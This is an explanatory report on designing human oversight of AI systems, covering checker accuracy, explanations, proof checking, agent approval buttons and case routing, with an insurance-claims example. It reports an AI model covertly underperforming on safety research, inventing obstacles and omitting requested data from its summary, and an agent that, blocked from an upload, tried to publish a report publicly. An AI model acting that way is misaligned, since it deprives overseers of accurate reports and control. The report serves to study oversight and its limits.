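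The result depends heavily on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a second handler decides the rejected claims from scratch and gets only one in five of the wrongly rejected proposals wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the gain rises from 15 to 51 claims. At 1%, the loss shrinks from 43.5 claims to about 4. This still assumes that the second handler corrects every caught error, which the insurer would have to check.

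Counting claims also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong proposal does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct one, the 6 errors caught at the 1% error rate count as 60, more than the 49.5 the handler adds. So checking can be worthwhile for refusals that could leave a family without a home, even if the same check on small payouts does more harm than good.

The formula also treats s and f as fixed, but they can change with e. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target missed it more often when it was rare. This matters for jobs such as luggage screening, where almost every bag is harmless. Later experiments by the same group suggested that when targets are rare, people more readily conclude that nothing is there, which also reduces false alarms.

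If handlers behave the same way, an accurate AI will lower both their catch rate and their false rejection rate. If s falls to 40% and f to 1%, a handler checking an AI with a 1% error rate loses about 6 claims per 1,000 instead of 43.5. She does less damage because she intervenes less, but she also lets through 6 of the 10 errors. Reading claims is different from searching images, so the effect may not be equally large. The insurer could measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the claims.

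### Explanations and other help for checkers

Many organisations try to help checkers by having the AI explain its answers. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. They compare two explanations that highlight text. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer immediately. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader may agree even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible.

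Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 comparisons in published studies. In 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, usually because it only described what had influenced the AI. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other 3 they did beat it, but people also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all 5 comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public, which may have influenced their sorting.

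Explanations can occasionally expose a mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But an explanation reassures people when the AI is wrong for a plausible reason, and it may lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis that the AI reached for a bad reason. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time.

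In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's work are worth showing to a checker. People recruited online judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people without help. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

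The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the AI's work and compared their accuracy on those 280 sentences. People without help were right 69.3% of the time, and people who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3%. Where the AI's verdict was correct, seeing the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, people who saw them did no worse than people without help.

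Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, to as much as 86%. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, people did significantly worse than they would have unaided. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. When the AI instead argued for both verdicts, people were about as accurate as without help, whether the AI was right or wrong, perhaps because they ignored it.

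Quotations may work better than a verdict because they let readers judge for themselves instead of encouraging them to agree. But the evidence is not very strong. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and only one significantly improved overall accuracy, which could be due to chance. When they repeated that version with 264 people, accuracy was similar at 75.1%, but they did not test an unaided group at the same time.

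The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy across all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full work along with its verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. A display that helps the insurer's new handlers may therefore mislead experienced ones.

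In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found less room for people to improve on the AI. They compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on questions that included general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have gained at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The method they tested gained 0.4 points, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

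Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on a set of questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The help mainly led people to adopt correct answers and did little to help them catch errors. Many of the questions were too hard for the participants, so specialists checking work in their own field might do better.

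An explanation may be most misleading when nobody can verify the answer. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, led by researchers at Harvard Business School, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions about 48 early-stage innovations. The evaluators could not look up whether the innovations would eventually succeed. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some also saw a written explanation with each recommendation. The explanations made evaluators rely more on the AI but did not strengthen their own judgement.

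*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that screeners with AI help rejected more proposals, especially on subjective criteria. The AI's written reasons influenced those subjective assessments at every level of expertise. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the explanations may have led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas, where overriding the AI could have improved the decision. These missed overrides are harder to establish than the increased reliance on AI, because it is difficult to know which rejected ideas would have succeeded.

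This is a reason for the insurer to control what its AI's explanations contain. If an explanation says "The photograph taken on 3 May shows a dry ceiling", a handler can check it by looking at the photograph. "The customer's account is not typical of water damage" may persuade her, but it gives her nothing to look up.

### When a computer checks every step

In mathematics and some kinds of software, a computer can do most of the checking. Proof assistants, such as the widely used Lean and Rocq, are programs that check proofs written in a precise language. The core of a proof assistant, called the kernel, tests every step against fixed logical rules.

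In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this is more than any human can digest. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They used several checkers written in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

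A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may replace a problem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. The checkers therefore had to rule out that Alpöge's files proved something easier than the Riemann hypothesis. They used two independent tools to confirm that the proved statement was identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

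New software seldom comes with a specification, a definition of what it should do, so someone has to write one. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in checking programs, announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how they made them. Many libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but these tests cannot try every input. Claude turned them into mathematical specifications and then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not cause a crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version.

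Developers no longer had to check every line of code, but they still needed to know what the proofs covered. The guarantees apply only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each specification, and only to programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time on a simulated system. For example, a proof that a library never crashes doesn't rule out wrong answers. Anyone relying on one of these proofs should therefore check whether the specification rules out the failures that matter for their use.

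Theorem has also tried to reduce the work of writing specifications. In its *lf-lean*, which concerns translating code from Rocq to Lean, people define a generator once and it produces the specification for each task. The human work then stays the same however many tasks the AI completes, but one mistake in the generator could affect every specification.

Bugs can remain in a program after parts of it have been proved correct, as happened with lean-zip, a compression program written by AI agents. The agents proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. That proof alone doesn't establish that lean-zip compresses anything, because the same statement would be true of a program that left the data unchanged. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having Claude attack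 lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it could crash the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a proof, and it found a serious memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

Even a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel (skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving a simplified example. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), the bug allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda. Using several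 checkers makes such a failure less likely but does not rule it out.

People also have to confirm that the proof describes the program that is running. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside researchers, produces evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its design exists as a paper, a Lean proof and working code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the three agree, and someone has to read through the Lean statements by hand to check.

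The insurer can't prove that a refusal is fair, but it could prove things about the program that calculates payouts, such as that no payout ever exceeds the policy limit. A program that always paid nothing would meet that requirement, so the specification should also state when the customer must receive money and how much. A handler who knows the policies is well placed to notice that kind of gap, even if she can't read the proof, but she can't anticipate everything. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz likewise says that software designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

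### Weak work without visible mistakes

A handler who looks for mistakes in an output may not notice that the AI did only part of the job. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some tasks without saying so. While using the model for AI safety research, OpenAI's researchers had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

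To test the suspicion, OpenAI gave the model pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. The researchers scored the results against a list of requirements that the model could not see. The model met about 10% of them on the safety version and about 16% on the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two versions.

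Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed most of the problem. The gap was initially 6 percentage points. It was still 4.7 points after OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model openly refused or decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every attempt in which the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. OpenAI's automatic monitors had not flagged most of the sessions that first worried its staff.

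OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it has not established the cause. It found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. When OpenAI employees used the model in their everyday work, its reasoning included an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures may be too low, because in the experiment the model usually did weaker work without any such decision in its reasoning. They also come from one model and an unusual kind of work, so an insurer can't use them to estimate how often its own AI leaves things out.

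Checking an output for errors can miss omissions, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. A researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. Someone checking the export for errors could have found every entry correct. To notice the omission, they would have had to compare the export with the request item by item.

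The insurer could have the same problem if its AI gave three sound reasons for refusing a claim but never opened the customer's photographs. A handler who checked only the three reasons would approve the refusal. She would do better to start by listing what the AI should have examined, then compare that list with the system's record of the files the AI opened, because the AI's account of its own work is not independent evidence.

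The handler should be just as careful when the AI reports that it could not do something. As with the maze, failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. One of OpenAI's researchers was stuck for days on a project with GPT-6 Astra and made quick progress after switching to another model. If the insurer's AI reports that it found nothing in the customer's favour, the handler can have a different model search the file, or search it herself when refusing the claim would do serious harm.

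## Approving the actions of an AI agent

A handler can check a finished refusal letter before releasing it, but an AI agent takes actions before its work is complete. Suppose the insurer introduces an agent that handles entire claims. It reads the file, emails the customer about a missing receipt, books a surveyor and sends the payment. If a handler saw only the result, it would be too late to stop the payment. Developers therefore often make agents pause before certain actions and wait for a person's approval.

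### What the buttons do

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a widely used toolkit for building agents, describes a typical arrangement. The agent acts by calling tools, such as one that sends emails, and fills in details such as the recipient and the text. The developer lists the tools that need a person's decision. When the agent tries to use one, the software saves the agent's progress and pauses until a person gives one of four answers. The agent then continues from the same point.

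| Answer | What happens next | Role | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool runs as the agent proposed | Verifying | The handler releases a payment of €1,900 |
| Reject | The tool does not run, and the agent receives the person's reason if she gives one | Verifying, plus supplying context if she gives a reason | She stops the payment and explains that the customer has changed banks |
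| Edit | The tool runs with the details the person entered | Modifying | She lowers the payment to €1,700 |
| Respond | The agent receives the person's message as the answer to its question | Supplying context | She tells the agent who was living in the house |

The handler has no separate button for selecting. If the agent proposes several actions at once, she accepts or rejects each one, which is one form of selecting. If the insurer wants her to choose among three payouts, the agent has to list them in a question, which she answers with "respond".

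LangChain warns against using the "respond" button to refuse an action, because the software passes the message to the agent as if the tool had succeeded. A handler who types "don't pay this" would stop the payment, but the agent might still tell the customer that the money is on its way. Large edits to an action can lead the agent to rethink its approach and run the tool again, possibly paying the customer twice. In one mode, the software tries to prevent this by telling the agent that a reviewer replaced its call on purpose.

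The developer can also write a rule that pauses the agent for approval only for some uses of a tool, such as payments above €5,000. The software applies the rule again when the agent resumes, and if the rule no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the person rejected its use. For example, a rule that required approval only until 5:00 pm could let through a payment that the agent proposed at 4:50 and the person rejected at 5:10.

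### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, on most subscription plans. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, Claude Code now uses an AI model to let safe actions run and block risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on how well people review approval requests.

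The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. No dangerous command ran, whatever the tester answered.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

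The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. This pattern fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

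Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. They may overestimate their own care, but they may also be more careful with their own files than the testers were with someone else's.

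One of the experiment's main limits is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that its staff had said the month before both that the company would publish evaluations and that the main risks were far lower than with the average human reviewer.

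The company also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A catch rate should also be reported with a false rejection rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for the experiment. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request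 to tidy up some code, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. The user has private information about what she meant by her request, which could make her review worthwhile.

People can do considerably better than 13.6% in other conditions. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task, and people stopped 59.6% of these on average. These were easier to spot than the rare dangers that Claude Code's users have to find among many technical commands, because the requests described each action in plain language and more than a third of them overstepped the task. Some participants may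 also have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

### Commands, consequences and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. These figures don't measure how often users catch mistakes. Most single actions are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be right, and a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with plans, probably because they can compare a plan with what they asked for.

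A single command can be almost impossible to judge, because a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but the script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, which some users preferred to answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

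A reviewer can misunderstand even a clear request if its meaning depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

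Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request with 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
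| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. The fuller requests also led people to reject more harmless actions. If rejecting a harmless action did as much harm as approving an unsafe one, the break-even formula for checkers would give about the same threshold for the first and last designs, and either would be worthwhile only if at least about 16% of requests were unsafe. The last design is therefore most useful where an unsafe action does far more harm than a needless refusal.

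Plans are easier to understand than commands, but people misjudge them too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the plan before the agent started. Their edits helped with one faulty plan but made plans worse on average, especially those that had been perfect. People also tended to trust faulty plans, perhaps because the plans looked clear and well organised.

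Even when the plan was of the highest quality, the agent carried it out wrongly in 235 of 717 cases, often by entering a wrong detail. On one trip-planning task, letting people step in during the work raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, because they could correct the agent's choice of itinerary. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are out of date. But someone who approves a plan to "pay the customer the repair cost" still can't tell from it whether the agent will enter the right amount.

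A reviewer can also check the work at a few points along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared this with checking only at the end. They used a mathematical model to place the checks where they would minimise the expected total time, including time spent redoing work after an error. Among 48 participants, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 preferred them. The saving comes from finding a mistake before the agent builds further steps on it. The result concerns time, so it doesn't establish that people would catch dangerous actions more often this way.

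### Whether agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-designed requests would not fully solve the problem, because a person using an agent has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them. She also gets less practice at the work and loses track of where the task stands, because the agent is doing it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. An insurance handler who has approved an agent's payouts for two years may no longer be able to work out a difficult one herself.

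Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could extend to the next model if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them. A tired reviewer who approves any confident summary would then teach the model to write confident summaries.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Strategic friction makes people think at important moments, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's.
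- Decision design reserves approval for actions that need human judgement, groups related actions for review, and leaves mechanical checks to software.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant.
- Training and exercises include regular work without AI.
- Workload and scheduling measures include breaks, rotation and shared shifts.
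- Role design gives the job to people with the right expertise and no reward for approving quickly.

Some of these measures have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge their performance. People may also dislike systems that slow them down.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that such tools are necessary, but point out that a tired person has to read the explanations too, and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. The third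 is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that safety rules require oversight now.

The paper's argument is stronger on attention than on lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session, but much of the evidence on skills comes from other kinds of automation, from students and writers using chatbots, or from users' own accounts. The paper does not test its remedies together. It also leaves open how useful human approval is when a separate automated check does better, as in Anthropic's experiment. The paper recommends automated checks for matters that require no judgement, but Anthropic's check also covers matters that do.

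Users may supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned to watch for trouble, but the higher rate doesn't prove that they supervise the agent better, because an agent that runs longer without approval also has more chances to go wrong in each turn.

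### A procedure for the insurer's agent

Suppose the claims agent takes 20 actions on each of 1,000 claims a week. A handler who had to approve all 20,000 in a 35-hour week would have about six seconds for each. The volunteers who judged Hossain and colleagues' most informative requests took a median of 33 seconds. The insurer therefore has to decide which actions she should review.

It can begin by listing every action the agent is able to take and what a mistake would cost to undo.

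| Action | What undoing it involves | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim file or the policy | Nothing to undo | Always allow |
| Change the claim record | Restoring the saved earlier version | Always allow, and review with the finished claim |
| Ask the customer for a receipt | An apology | Allow up to two emails per claim |
| Pay up to €500 | Asking for the money back | Allow, and review a sample |
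| Pay more than €5,000, or refuse a claim | A dispute, or a customer who gives up | Live approval |
| Send files to an unknown address | Impossible | Never allow |

The division by reversibility rests mainly on judgement, and none of the experiments above tested it. Anthropic's automatic mode uses a similar division. Reading files needs no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which a user can review and undo. Riskier actions go to the automated check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes other companies' tiered systems and Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Agreement among companies doesn't show that the division prevents harm. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the insurer's systems. For example, the second row of the table is wrong if nobody keeps earlier versions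 of the claim record.

There is better evidence that the rules must allow or forbid some actions outright. Another 35 of Yan's participants wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most decisions back to them later, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. The share of such actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually. For private data, "never" would have stopped every overreaching action without blocking any necessary one, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". The insurer should therefore have someone who knows the claims process write the rules, and should question whether each "ask" is needed.

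For complicated claims, the handler reviews the agent's plan before the agent starts work. She checks whether the plan pursues the right goal and whether it omits anything she knows about. She doesn't polish the wording, because edits often made good plans worse. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people will engage with this task, but nobody has shown that they reject the right plans.

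She then reviews the finished claim before the agent sends the payment or refusal. This second review is worthwhile because He and colleagues found errors even after perfect plans, and because no plan would have mentioned the auditor's file. She should see the amount, the recipient and the source of each, taken from the system's own records rather than the agent's summary. It is plausible, but untested, that she will catch more errors this way than by approving requests one at a time.

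Large payments and refusals still need live approval. If there are 150 a week, a handler who does nothing else has 14 minutes for each. Anthropic's finding that attention fell as requests accumulated supports keeping the number low. So does *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires and concludes that sending her more actions can make the system less safe, though it did not test real people. The exact cut-off of €5,000 is a judgement. An automated check could also screen these actions first, but the insurer would have to test it on claims, because Anthropic's 89% figure applies to dangerous computer commands.

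When the handler rejects an action, the form should include a question about whether she objects to that step or to the whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues recommend making. An agent told only "no" may try to reach the same goal another way. At Anthropic, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public website. A claims agent that can't pay €6,000 at once might try twelve payments of €500, each of which the insurer's rules would allow.

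## Deciding which role belongs at which step

The insurer's handlers could now add notes to claims, pick payouts from lists, edit figures, check letters and approve an agent's payments. They don't have time to do all of that for 1,000 claims a week, and some of it would lower the number of correct decisions. So the insurer has to decide at which steps a person should act, in which role and on which claims.

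### Five steps and three questions

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. An air traffic system, for example, might collect and sort radar data automatically but leave the choice of route to the controller.

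With today's AI it helps to split the selection of a decision in two, because an AI can propose options and leave a person to decide among them. That makes five steps. The insurer's AI gathers the claim file, analyses it against the policy, proposes one or more decisions, settles on one, and acts by sending a payment or a letter. At each step, the insurer asks three questions:

1. What does a person know, or what can she do, that the AI cannot? The answer should be specific, such as "she took the customer's call" or "she can ring the plumber". "She has good judgement" is not enough, because the AI may judge the same file just as well.
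2. How cheaply can she check the AI's work? Looking up a clause takes seconds, but deciding whether a customer is lying means investigating the claim again.
3. Can the insurer undo an error? It can restore a claim record from a saved copy, but a customer who gives up after a wrong refusal may never come back.

A person's role depends mostly on what she knows or can do. The more effort each check takes, the fewer insurance claims she can review. If the insurer can't undo an error, she has to act before the AI's output takes effect. Otherwise, she can review it later.

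Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, list similar considerations, including how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's, how hard it is to get more, and how much time the decision allows. They drew the list from workshops and earlier research and did not test it. Considering how hard it is to get more information is useful at the insurer, because a handler who knows nothing extra about a claim may still be the only one who can phone the customer.

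| Step | Role that usually fits | When to use it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Supplying context | A person knows a fact, goal or constraint that no connected system holds | She doesn't realise that the fact matters, or she adds an opinion and the AI repeats it |
| Analysing it | Verifying single findings | She can compare a finding with its source in seconds | She reads the AI's summary instead of the source |
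| Proposing options | Selecting | The AI's first choice is often wrong, and she can recognise the right one | The right answer is not on the list, or she passes over a correct first choice |
| Deciding | Modifying, including overrides | She has a specific reason to change the result and could not give it to the AI earlier | She changes figures that were already right, or stays too close to a wrong one |
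| Acting | Verifying before release | The insurer cannot undo the action | She approves out of habit after many harmless requests |

The table is a judgement based on experiments that mostly studied one role at a time. It doesn't mean every claim needs a person at every step. Suppose a customer claims €90 for a broken window and uploads the receipt. No handler has spoken to her, software can check the sum, and the insurer can ask for the money back if something is wrong. The AI can settle that claim alone, and a handler can review a sample of similar claims.

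When a family claims €30,000 after a kitchen fire, the handler may know what the fire brigade said on the phone, so she should add it before the AI analyses the claim. If the AI proposes a refusal, she should check that the policy really excludes the cause of the fire before the letter goes out, because the check takes only a minute or two and a wrong refusal could leave the family without a kitchen. She has no reason to polish the letter's wording or to choose among three versions of it.

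### Guiding, choosing and editing compared

Few experiments have compared several roles on the same task. In an early one, *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023), 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing each produced headlines for 20 news articles. Some wrote unaided. For each article, the others picked one of three headlines written by GPT-3.5, a leading language model in mid-2022. Some of them could first choose keywords for the headlines to emphasise, and some could also edit the headline they had picked. Another 20 people then ranked these headlines, the published headline and one written by the AI alone from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

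| How the headline came about | Average rank | Time for 20 headlines, without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.8 | 37 minutes |
| Selecting | 3.7 | 11 minutes |
| Choosing keywords, then selecting | 3.4 | 14 minutes |
| Choosing keywords, selecting and editing | 3.4 | 33 minutes |
| AI alone | 3.2 | No human time |
| Published headline | 3.2 | Not measured |

Choosing keywords took about three more minutes than selecting alone and produced better headlines. The option to edit added another 19 minutes and made no measurable difference to quality. Most edits were small, such as changing "ruining the environment" to "contributing to climate change". That change may well make a headline more accurate, but the overall ranks did not reflect it. People who only selected did significantly worse than the AI alone, so their choices probably lowered the quality.

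Ding and colleagues added each role on top of the previous ones, so their experiment can't show what editing would do without the other two. The AI also suggested the keywords, so people were steering it without giving it new information. The numbers are mainly of historical interest, because each group had only ten people and the model is now obsolete. The insurer could still test whether a minute of guidance before the AI writes a letter saves several minutes of editing afterwards.

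### Which cases need a person

Routing means choosing which cases go to a person and which the AI decides alone. The obvious rule is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out when this rule is right in their fact-checking experiment. People in that experiment gave their own information too much weight.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw the AI's probability, x, that each statement was true. The researchers had first corrected these probabilities against known answers. Let V(x) be the share of statements with probability x that people classify correctly when they see x. An AI working alone would call a statement true if x is above one half and false otherwise, so it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should therefore decide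 only if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

When the AI was guessing (x = 50%), people were right 62% of the time. When it was nearly certain, people spent less time on the statements and did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often. People did better than the AI only when x was between about 33% and 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested several ways of dividing the work with new participants.

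| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without the AI on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people who see its probability on the rest | 74.9% |

Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. An AI's probability is not very informative when the AI is unsure. Assistance helped much more when people had to decide every case, as an organisation might require. Seeing the AI's probability then raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a simpler signal with only three levels worked just as well. An organisation should therefore think first about which cases to automate, or about what to show people if it can't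 automate any.

The AI in the experiment was GPT-4o without internet access. In a 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and web search. That model alone would be right 86.4% of the time. The best division of work would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%. If people decided everything with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. They probably understate the model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

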